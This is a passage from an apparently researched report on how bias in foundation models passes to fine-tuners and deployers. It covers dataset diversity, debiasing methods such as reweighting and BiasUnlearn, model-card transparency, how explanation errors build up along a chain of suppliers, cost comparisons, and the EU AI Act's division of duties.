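The retrained model did less well on accuracy. For 600 of the questions, the researchers had two OpenAI models compare its answers with uncensored answers obtained from the original R1. One judged R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. This is only moderate evidence, because the judges were AI models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's approach with their own. But *R1dacted* also reports a clear error. When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, Perplexity's model wrongly described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author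 of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed.

Perplexity had tested its model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, but its model card describes this as a test for evasive or sanitised answers, not false ones. DeepSeek is responsible for the censorship that Perplexity tried to remove. Perplexity seems to have introduced the errors about Qin itself, since the original R1 got those facts right once it answered.

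## What developers say about more diverse data, and what they have done

Perplexity retrained a finished model to remove a bias that DeepSeek had put there. Developers of foundation models have also proposed acting earlier, by training on more diverse data. Stability AI told the US House of Representatives in 2023 that datasets representing more cultures, languages and values "can help to mitigate the risk of bias". It also explained that a model trained only on pictures of sunsets might learn that the sky is always orange, a different fault that varied data prevents. Pictures of the sky at noon would correct that. A model that draws most engineers as men would need pictures of female engineers, not just more pictures of women.

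### Models for particular countries

Stability AI made a more specific promise after journalists tested Stable Diffusion. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) describes 5,100 generated images covering 14 jobs and three categories related to crime. About 3% of the judges in the images were women, compared with 34% of real US judges. A Stability AI spokesperson replied that all AI models reflect the datasets they learn from, and that the company would train open models on data from particular countries and cultures, though it had not yet begun. Canva, whose design software includes an image generator built on Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that it was preparing a "de-biased" version.

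Over the next 18 months, Stability AI released models for Japanese and Arabic. The first was a language model with seven billion parameters. According to Stability AI's *Japanese StableLM, Marking Entry into International Language Model Market*, the model's training text was mostly Japanese and English, and the company intended to build more models that reflect Japanese culture and aesthetics.

The later models adapted general ones. Stability AI's *Introducing Japanese Stable LM Beta* (2023) presents six language models that the company fine-tuned by continuing to train Llama 2, which Meta had originally trained. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes how Stability AI fine-tuned its own Stable LM 2 on more than 100 billion Arabic tokens. The resulting chatbot beat models eight times its size on some tests of general knowledge and Arabic culture.

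The release closest to what Bloomberg had tested was an image generator from November 2023. Stability AI's model card, *Japanese Stable Diffusion XL*, says the company fine-tuned SDXL with a method that, like LoRA, trains few new values. The company wanted the model to learn Japanese expressions "while preserving the versatility of the pre-trained model". The Japanese version therefore probably keeps whatever else SDXL learned from its original data, including its gender skew. It might set its pictures in Osaka and still show most engineers as men. The card has one general sentence on bias and no measurements, so a customer can't tell from it whether the skew remains.

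These releases only partly fulfil the promise. They probably serve Japanese and Arabic speakers better, but Stability AI has given no evidence that they are less prone to stereotypes. Companies other than the original trainer can also do this kind of adaptation. In *Japanese Stable Diffusion*, rinna describes fine-tuning the original Stable Diffusion on images with Japanese captions, because the English captions in that model's training data had skewed its pictures towards Western culture.

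### Captions in Stable Diffusion 3.5

By October 2024, Stability AI was advertising diversity as a feature of its main product, promising images "representative of the world, not just one type of person" in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*. Hanno Basse, the company's chief technology officer, credited the training captions for this diversity. Each training picture had several captions, and the shorter ones took priority, according to TechCrunch's *Stability claims its newest Stable Diffusion models generate more ‘diverse’ images*.

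This could well work, because Seshadri and colleagues found that older versions mostly reflected the pictures whose captions didn't mention gender. Women were 10% of the engineers in those pictures, compared with 25% overall. If every picture of an engineer also had the short caption "an engineer", the prompt would match all of them, and a model that reflected its data faithfully would draw women about 25% of the time. To go beyond 25%, Stability AI would need more pictures of female engineers or some other correction.

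The announcement gives no figures to support the claim, and TechCrunch could not check it because Stability AI had not provided early access. The company also says it deliberately made the model's pictures vary more between attempts, to preserve a range of styles. That is different from diversity in the people shown, since a model could draw the same man in many styles.

### Filtering and reweighting at OpenAI

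OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering a dataset can make it more biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures, then removed about 5% of its training data. Most of the removed pictures did not break the company's rules. OpenAI preferred to remove too much because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to remove something it has learned.

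To see what the filter had done, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised poses more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

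It then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses (86 ÷ 180). The average change can be small even when the change for a particular subject, such as chief executives, is much larger.

OpenAI's solution was to make some of the remaining pictures count more in training. It mixed equal numbers of pictures from the two datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each picture x came from. The weight of a picture was

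w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x).

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. A picture of a dog then has a probability of (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of coming from the unfiltered set and 0.4 of coming from the filtered set, so its weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

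With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model using these weights, and its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. The calculation needs both datasets, so a company with only the finished model could not have made this correction.

Reweighting removed the bias that the filter had added but left the bias already in the original data. The unfiltered model also drew more male than female chief executives, and OpenAI described fixing the original data as a difficult problem beyond the scope of the work. Reweighting can't bring back variety either, because it gives more weight to existing images without adding new ones.

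OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images for its next generator and added narrower ones for the worst categories, partly to make the model less biased against drawing women. Even so, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures looked disproportionately White, young and female by default.

### Corrections made after training

Companies can also leave the model unchanged and alter users' prompts before they reach it. OpenAI announced such a correction in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applies when a prompt describes a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company did not publish the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to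 12% or from 8% to 96%.

In DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites a vague request as a detailed prompt, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a wider range of people. The company scored several versions on how closely the rewritten prompts matched its aims. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, which achieved about a fifth of the largest gain in these tests. The company cited speed, performance and user experience as its reasons.

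OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to non-human things. The model also relies on its own associations to fill in details the prompt leaves out. For example, one prompt described a guitarist's ethnicity but not a violinist's. When the guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as "African" had no such effect.

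Google had a more public failure with its Gemini chatbot in 2024. According to TechCrunch, when users asked for historical subjects such as a Roman legion, Gemini showed groups of people who could not have been there. Google had corrected one inaccuracy but introduced another, because a rule that adds variety to every request for people applies to an ancient army as well as a modern fire station. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for nearly six months while it developed a fix.

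These corrections are part of a company's service, so a fine-tuner that downloads an open model has to build its own. Leaving the corrections to users is also unreliable. The non-profit Common Sense Media reviewed Stable Diffusion and found that it still produced racial and gender stereotypes when testers told it to avoid bias.

### Political lean in language models

Makers of language models also cite training data as a source of bias, as Google DeepMind does in its model card for Gemma 4. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left and attributed this to the kinds of training data available on the internet.

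Meta's explanation fits the finding of Ceron and colleagues that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in three developers' pretraining data. It leaves out Meta's own decisions in choosing the data and in the later instruction tuning, which can weaken a slant. Blaming the internet for a bias is a claim about pretraining data, but when a developer says a new model is more balanced, it could be referring to the data, the later training or both. A fine-tuner needs to know which, because if the developer corrected the slant only in instruction tuning, a company that starts from the untuned foundation model will not get the correction.

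### Tests of worldwide data

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether more diverse data helps in *No Filter* (2024), using SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. Developers usually train such models only on pictures with English captions. The researchers compared this with training on pictures from the whole web, after machine-translating the non-English captions into English. Every model trained on ten billion image-text pairs, so none had the advantage of longer training.

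The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, while a model trained on worldwide data identified it correctly. The table shows how often several versions recognised landmarks from 84 countries and the mostly Western pictures in ImageNet.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Equal parts English and worldwide, mixed throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
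| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |

Training on worldwide data improved results on landmarks but slightly lowered the score on ImageNet, one of the benchmarks developers report most often. A developer who wants a high ImageNet score therefore has a reason to keep the English filter.

The two bottom rows show models that began with English data and later switched to worldwide data. The one that switched for the last sixth of its training closed less than half of the gap in landmarks, even though that sixth was about 1.7 billion pairs, far more than most fine-tuners could collect. The one that switched after two-thirds of its training reached 49.2%, so the gap can close, but only with training on a scale closer to the original trainer's.

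Training on worldwide data first and English data last gave the better compromise. The model matched the English-only one on ImageNet and did somewhat better on landmarks, though the final English stage erased more than half of the benefit of the worldwide data. A fine-tuner who adds narrow data can therefore lose much of what the original trainer gained from diverse data.

Pouget and colleagues also tested their models on photos of household objects from Dollar Street. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points, but a product built on that model would still fail to recognise objects from poor homes far more often than those from rich ones.

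The researchers measured whether models recognise things from different places and explicitly excluded social stereotypes. Their results support Stability AI's statement to Congress if bias means unequal error rates, but they are not evidence that worldwide data would stop a model from linking women with nursing.

### Larger datasets and quality filters

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, also from Google DeepMind, covers both kinds of bias. The researchers trained models on one, ten and 100 billion different examples, again with equal amounts of computing. Going from ten to 100 billion made no significant difference on the usual Western benchmarks, but it helped with less familiar material. One model's accuracy at naming the country where a Dollar Street photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

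More training data did not reduce stereotypes. The largest model matched random ImageNet pictures with "male" rather than "female" 86.8% of the time after training on one billion examples, 85.0% after ten billion and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its tendency to match men and women with different jobs, such as manager and secretary, did not decrease either.

The researchers conclude that more data narrows differences in error rates, but their figures are less clear. When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples, the gap between world regions shrank by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points in all three sizes of model. The gap between rich and poor homes shrank by 0.9 points in two sizes and grew by 0.6 points in the third. That gap stayed at about 30 points throughout, so a developer that relied on more data alone would still be far from closing it.

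Quality filters can reduce diversity. Developers often use CLIP to discard pictures whose captions don't seem to match, as LAION did. The researchers used it to select five billion English image-caption pairs and compared them with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Models trained on the filtered data scored higher on Western benchmarks but lower on tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, trained on raw web data in many languages, also lowered scores on the cultural tests. Presumably, filters are worse at matching captions to pictures of subjects that were rare in their own training data.

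Developers do not have to train on everything. When Pouget and colleagues filtered out about 60% of their data, the worldwide version kept its advantage over the English one. Developers can also give scarce material more weight. In the 100-billion-example study, seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% improved results in those languages with little harm to results in the others. For Maori, that meant showing the model the same material about a thousand times as often, which is no substitute for more Maori text and pictures.

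### What counts as diverse

A developer can call almost any dataset diverse. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and only 56.3% came with details of quality control. In these datasets, "diverse" could refer to clothes, weather, ethnicity or sentence structure. Four datasets were described as showing diverse weather, but one had nine weather categories and another had three.

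Dataset creators often treated size as proof of diversity. Almost half of the papers also relied on the performance of a model trained on the data, which is weak evidence because a model can score well by learning a shortcut. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) finds that it is still often unclear which definition of diversity a paper uses.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset creators say what kind of diversity they mean, choose a countable measure of it and check that the finished dataset has it. They apply this advice to SA-1B, a collection of 11 million licensed photographs whose creators emphasised its geographical diversity. Unlike most creators, SA-1B's defined their measures clearly. But they inferred the country from each picture's caption, where "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Counting pictures by country also can't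 show whether they present a stereotype of that country.

General-purpose measures exist too. One that Zhao and colleagues suggest is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many truly different items a dataset contains:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table that records how similar each pair of items is, with every entry divided by the number of items. If a set contains two identical pictures of a street and two identical pictures of a market, and the street and market pictures have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. The score depends on which model is used to measure similarity. It also doesn't show who is missing from the data. A hundred portraits of men in a hundred very different places could score close to 100 with no women in the set.

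Even when the people in a model's images can be counted clearly, judging whether the images are biased requires a population to compare them with. Bloomberg compared Stable Diffusion's images with the US workforce, while OpenAI said it wanted DALL-E 2 to reflect the world's population. If 34% of the judges a model depicted were women, its images would match the US workforce but not the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges that DALL-E 3's defaults may not match the population of any particular place. That may be a reasonable choice for a product used worldwide, but a developer fine-tuning the model in one country needs to know about it.

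### Consent and cost

Making a dataset more diverse can mean collecting more pictures of people it has left out, who may not want to contribute. Stability AI told Congress that its training data was collected in line with the files website owners use to refuse automated collection, and that it would honour artists' requests to be left out of future models. By March 2023, artists had removed 80 million images, according to TechCrunch. These arrangements let artists and website owners refuse, but they are often not the people in the pictures.

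Refusals could also skew the data. The 80 million refused images are about 3% of the 2.3 billion images with English captions in LAION's collection, not far below the 5% that OpenAI's filter removed. If the artists who opt out draw different subjects from those who don't, removing their work will change the mix of subjects in the remaining pictures. Trainers can use OpenAI's word count, which took only a few minutes on hundreds of millions of captions, to check whether this has happened and made a model less fair to other people.

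Paying photographers, as SA-1B's makers did through another company, makes permission easier to get and lets developers request pictures that the web lacks. Pouget and colleagues found that tourists probably took many of the pictures of non-Western countries in one popular test set, so even a dataset with pictures from every country may show mainly what visitors notice.

Little of the money invested in AI training data goes to poorer countries. The World Bank puts venture capital investment in the industry at $32 billion by 2023, with 56% of it in the United States and 17% in China. Countries outside the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India received 6% in total. English is spoken by 19% of people but accounts for 45% of web addresses, so a developer that trains on the cheapest data available will get a lot of English.

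Timing also affects the cost. In experiments by Pouget and colleagues, a short period of further training was often enough to shift the balance between Western and worldwide performance, while training a new model on a better data mixture cost more than 12 times as much. An original trainer that plans the mixture before its first run avoids paying for a second one. After release, it has much less reason to start again, particularly if the customers who bear the cost of the bias cannot recover it from the trainer.

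## Who can find an inherited bias, and who can remove it

A better data mixture helps only the next model. Once a model is in use, the party that can notice its bias is often not the one that can correct it. The original trainer can search the training data and retrain the model, but it may never see the people affected by a derivative model. A hospital that uses the derivative sees those people every day but can't change the model's weights.

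| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original trainer | The training data, the weights and every training stage | Everything before release; afterwards, only the copies it hosts |
| Fine-tuner with downloaded weights | The weights, the model's internal activity and its own data | Any weight |
| Fine-tuner using a paid interface | Its own data and the model's outputs | The examples it uploads, its prompts and a few settings |
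| Deployer | The product's outputs and the people affected | Prompts, cut-offs, human review and whether to use the product |

A company that fine-tunes through a paid interface uploads examples to the trainer's servers and gets access to a customised model, but not its weights. It can compare the model's error rates between groups as well as anyone. Without the weights, though, it can't look inside the model for words with gendered representations, as the Wells Fargo researchers did with BERT, or add a correction that someone else has made.

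A customer's test results may also go out of date without warning. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an update to an upstream model can make the products built on it behave unexpectedly. Six of the 13 companies in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index publish no policy on how they number and retire model versions, so a customer may not know that the model it uses in June differs from the one it tested in March.

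### What trainers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it makes public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers made several of the old ones stricter.

Companies scored very low on training data, earning 31% of the available points for describing how they acquired it and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 earned no points for properties. Publishing the weights made little difference. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let people download their flagship models, but each earned only one of the five points for data properties.

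Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. That is probably true, but IBM earned every point on data, so a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. The question covers every kind of risk, so a company could earn the point without publishing any figures on bias. Wan and colleagues note that companies may fear lawsuits if they report risks.

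Trainers also lack information. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, report that they don't know enough about how their customers use their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting their models' effects, while new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator may eventually lead to a correction, but a fine-tuner can't use it to choose a base model.

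### What model cards pass on

Estimates of how many model cards discuss bias vary widely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found words related to harmful bias or homogenisation in 183 (37%) of the cards for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of a sample of 100 cards discussed bias, though often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

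Cards for less popular models may contain less information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the same site, and only 10% had an entry for safety risks. The studies counted different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. However, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and related topics.

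According to Chae and colleagues, the safety sections of model cards often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but describe no test or observed failure, so a fine-tuner can't tell which groups to test for bias. They also describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs without disclosing this in its card. Someone who finds a bias in such a model may blame the wrong company's data.

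Documentation also tends to shrink as models pass from one developer to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the parent's model card was, on average, about twice as long as the derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the card.

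Length is only a rough guide, since a short model card that links to a thorough one may lose nothing important. But an automatically generated card can't list a bias that appeared during fine-tuning unless somebody has tested for it.

### Explanations along a chain

Someone turned down for a job might ask why, and an accurate answer could reveal an inherited bias. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that depends on three components: one reads scanned documents, the next extracts the text, and a third predicts the candidate's quality. If four different companies own the tool and its three components, the employer has to base its explanation partly on what the other companies tell it.

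A common type of explanation estimates how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The company makes many small changes to the input, records the results and fits a straight line to them. For a model g and an input z, the explanation is the matrix W that minimises the average value of

‖g(z + δu) − g(z) − Wᵀu‖²,

where u is a random change and δ sets its size. The entries of W are slopes. One might show, for example, that each year of career break lowers a candidate's quality rating by 2 points.

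The employer explains the final decision by multiplying the slopes along the chain. If a year of career break lowers the quality rating by 2 points, and the employer's own tool lowers the recommendation by 3 points for each point of rating lost, then a year of career break lowers the recommendation by 6 points. Since women take more career breaks than men, the employer would want to know this. But if both companies' estimates are 10% too high, the employer calculates 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26 points, which is 21% too high. With five such estimates in a row, the error would be 61%.

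Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for random errors. Let d be the number of models in the chain, e_d the expected squared error in the first company's explanation, and e₁ the expected squared error in the last company's. Then

e₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) e_d + C₄ (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

The constants C₃ and C₄ depend on how noisy each company's estimates are and how strongly the models react to their inputs. If C₃ = 2, C₄ = 1 and e_d = 1, the limit on the error is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 31 for five. The researchers also show that no smaller limit would hold in general.

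The error grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. If C₃ is below 1, the error levels off however long the chain gets, so accurate explanations of models that react mildly could stay accurate over a long chain. Hopkins and colleagues did not measure C₃ for commercial products.

In simulations, they built branching chains of small neural networks, with invented data on 12 features, and explained 100 cases in each of 50 trials. For each case, they compared the explanation assembled along the chain with one made by someone who had access to the whole system. The two explanations agreed less as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers.

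The researchers then calculated how much a person following each explanation would have to change their inputs to reverse the decision. The change was consistently larger with the assembled explanation, so a rejected applicant who followed the employer's advice might spend effort on the wrong things. Because the networks were not realistic products, the simulations support the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

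An employer could avoid the problem by querying the whole chain itself. One explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which Hopkins and colleagues estimate could multiply the cost of using the upstream models by several orders of magnitude. At one cent per query, 1,000 queries would add $10 to the cost of a rejection.

An employer can detect a bias by comparing rejection rates for equally qualified people, even if the other companies' explanations contain errors, because the comparison uses only the final decisions. It needs the explanations when it wants to know which supplier should fix the problem.

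### Undoing an upstream choice

A fine-tuner may also want to change something the original trainer did on purpose. Suppose a trainer makes a medical model's predictions independent of sex, but a clinic wants to use the model to predict a disease that is much more common in women. The clinic also wants its predictions to be independent of age. The second theorem of Hopkins and colleagues concerns this kind of conflict when the fine-tuner retrains only the last layer.

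They write the trainer's constraint as

f_p(X) ⊥ X₁ | Z.

This means that once Z is known, a person's sex, X₁, gives no further information about the base model's output, f_p(X). If Z is empty, the average prediction must be the same for both sexes. If Z is the true outcome, the error rates must be the same for both.

Real models satisfy such constraints only approximately. Let ε_p be the most that the base model's average output changes with X₁, and ε_v the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. Let η_v measure how far the fine-tuned model's output depends on age, X₂, which the clinic wants to keep small. The theorem states that

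(ε_v ÷ ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the weights that the fine-tuner learns, and C₅ and C₆ depend on the models.

Suppose C₅ is 1, C₆ is 10 and ε_p is 0.01. If the clinic keeps ε_v at 0.01, ‖r‖ must be at least 1, so η_v must be at least 0.1. If it raises ε_v to 0.05 to let sex affect its predictions, ‖r‖ must be at least 5 and η_v at least 0.5. This undoes the trainer's constraint but makes the clinic's predictions depend more on age. In practice, C₆ can change with the weights the clinic learns, so the trade-off has no fixed rate.

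To test the idea, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers based on ResNet-18 to distinguish water birds from land birds. Water birds usually appeared against water, and the researchers treated the background as the sensitive attribute. They trained each model to minimise

classification error + α × unfairness,

with α between 0 and 25.6. They used three definitions of unfairness, and varied both the definition and α separately for the base models and the fine-tuned ones.

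The more strongly the base model was constrained to be fair, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost in reaching a given level of fairness. The definition of fairness used in training the base model also affected this trade-off more than the one used in fine-tuning. This is a problem for a trainer that wants to correct a bias for everyone, because a strong correction may suit some fine-tuners and handicap others. These results may not apply to large language models, which have far more capacity to satisfy several aims at once, because the experiment used pictures of birds and the same task at both stages.

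Hopkins and colleagues stress that the result is not an argument against fairness constraints. A trainer that sets none also makes a choice that fine-tuners must accept.

### Correcting the base model once

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues made an early attempt to correct a model once for many later uses. They trained RoBERTa on one task while penalising it for a known bias, discarded its last layer, and fine-tuned the rest on another dataset with no further correction.

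One set of tests measured the tendency of hate speech classifiers to flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. The researchers used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They corrected the model's bias on one source and then fine-tuned it on the other. The table shows how much the final classifiers' false alarm rates varied between the names of different groups, so lower scores are better.

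| Correction | Fine-tuned on Gab | Fine-tuned on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| None, but with the same extra training upstream | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Upstream | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| During fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the apparent benefit of the upstream correction came from the extra training on hate speech, which helped even without any penalty for bias. Correcting the bias during fine-tuning worked much better, as the researchers acknowledge, but it lowered the Gab classifier's accuracy score from 49.6 to 43.4. With the upstream correction, the score was 49.9.

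The method was less reliable when the task changed. After an upstream correction on biographies, a model fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to had a slightly larger gender gap than one with no upstream training (9.3 against 8.0). This helps to explain why Steed and colleagues, who corrected RoBERTa's general associations, saw hardly any effect on its treatment of biographies. Attempts to correct two or three biases in the same base model had mixed results.

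A more recent method, BiasUnlearn, has produced better results on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained a LoRA addition to minimise

L = 0.4 L_forget + 0.4 L_retain + 0.2 L_KL.

The first term lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, the second raises the probability of sentences that contradict the stereotype, and the third penalises changes in how the model handles unrelated text. If the model starts to favour the opposite of a stereotype, the method swaps the two sets of sentences.

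The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, so the ideal score is 50. To check each model's general language ability, they also measured how often it favoured a meaningful sentence over an irrelevant one. They then loaded the correction they had trained on each foundation model, unchanged, into the instruction-tuned version.

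| Model | Stereotype score, before and after | Language score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, foundation | 65.2 → 49.9 | 92.3 → 90.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, foundation | 67.7 → 51.7 | 94.1 → 93.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 65.2 → 53.6 | 89.9 → 89.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.0 → 50.8 | 91.1 → 89.8 |

The loss in ability was small. On a conversation test scored out of ten, the instruction-tuned Llama fell from 7.83 to 7.71 with the correction loaded, while Mistral rose from 6.60 to 6.76. But the method depends heavily on the second term. Without it, the older GPT-2 Large had a language score of 57.7 instead of 93.0.

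The advantage of loading the correction after instruction tuning is that the tuning can't erase it. In the experiment on edited copies of Stable Diffusion, the edit came first, and fine-tuning weakened every correction. Instruction tuning evidently left enough of the original Llama and Mistral models in place for a correction trained on the original weights to work on the tuned ones.

Liu and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that developers will no longer need to correct each model separately. They tested the transfer on only two instruction-tuned models, both made by the companies that had trained the foundation models. A clinic's model, fully fine-tuned on the clinic's own records, might have changed too much for the correction to work. A distilled model with a different design could not load the correction.

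Biases can also remain when the average score is close to 50. Mistral's gender score was still 57.3 after the transfer, down from 72.2. The training and test sentences came from the same collection, which covers gender, profession, race and religion. When the researchers corrected the instruction-tuned Llama directly and tested it on other material, it produced half as many gender-biased text continuations as before, but almost as many gender-biased replies in conversation.

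### An illustrative cost comparison

In one experiment by Christian and colleagues, the difference between Llama and Gemma nearly disappeared at 100,000 preference pairs. If 100 fine-tuners each collected that many to remove the same inherited bias, they would collect ten million pairs in total, which would cost $10 million at an assumed price of $1 per pair.

A single upstream correction might use about as many examples as BiasUnlearn, which needed 12,562 and ran on four graphics processors. At an assumed $10 for each carefully written example, the data would cost about $126,000. Adding $200,000 for testing brings the total to $326,000, or about a thirtieth of the cost of the separate corrections. The upstream correction would be cheaper for as few as four fine-tuners. (Computing costs are left out, as is the final test of each product, which every fine-tuner needs either way.)

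By the reasoning about the cheapest cost avoider, that would make the original trainer the natural party to pay. But the result depends on several assumptions, and changing any of these could reverse it:

- **Both methods remove the same bias.** The 100,000 pairs reduced a difference in values between reward models, while BiasUnlearn reduced stereotypes. Nobody has shown that 12,562 examples would do for values.
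- **Fine-tuners work separately.** If they shared one set of 100,000 pairs, it would cost them $100,000 in total.
- **People compare the answers.** If AI models did it for less than about three cents per pair, the separate corrections would be cheaper, though the judges might add biases of their own.
- **The data have no other use.** A fine-tuner that was going to collect 100,000 pairs anyway, to make its product more helpful, may pay very little extra.
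- **A small addition to the weights is enough.** IBM told Wan and colleagues that building its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. If the trainer had to rebuild a model of that size, the saving would disappear, and the largest models cost far more.
- **The correction harms nobody else.** If it made 10,000 other derivatives worse by $1,000 each, the damage would come to $10 million.

The comparison also assumes that the original trainer makes the upstream correction, but others can correct an open model. Liu and colleagues, who work at a Chinese university and at People's Daily Online, needed only the published weights to correct models from Meta and Mistral AI. A university or a group of fine-tuners could do the same and publish the correction as a separate add-on, so that anyone whose product it harmed could leave it out. If a model is available only through a paid interface, the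 company that hosts it would have to apply the correction or let its customers do so.

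## How European Union law divides the duties

A company may have no legal duty to remove a bias, even if it could do so cheaply. In the European Union, most such duties come from the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and general-purpose models (its term for foundation models) according to their capability. Apart from bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe.

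Most duties under the AI Act fall on the "provider", which develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Unlike Teichmann, the Act does not treat fine-tuners as a separate group. A fine-tuner may be the provider of a model, a high-risk system, both or neither.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start.

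| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

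The delay also lets more products avoid the rules. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.) A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the provider having to examine the tool's data for bias. The regulation does not specify whether fine-tuning the tool on new data would count as a significant change.

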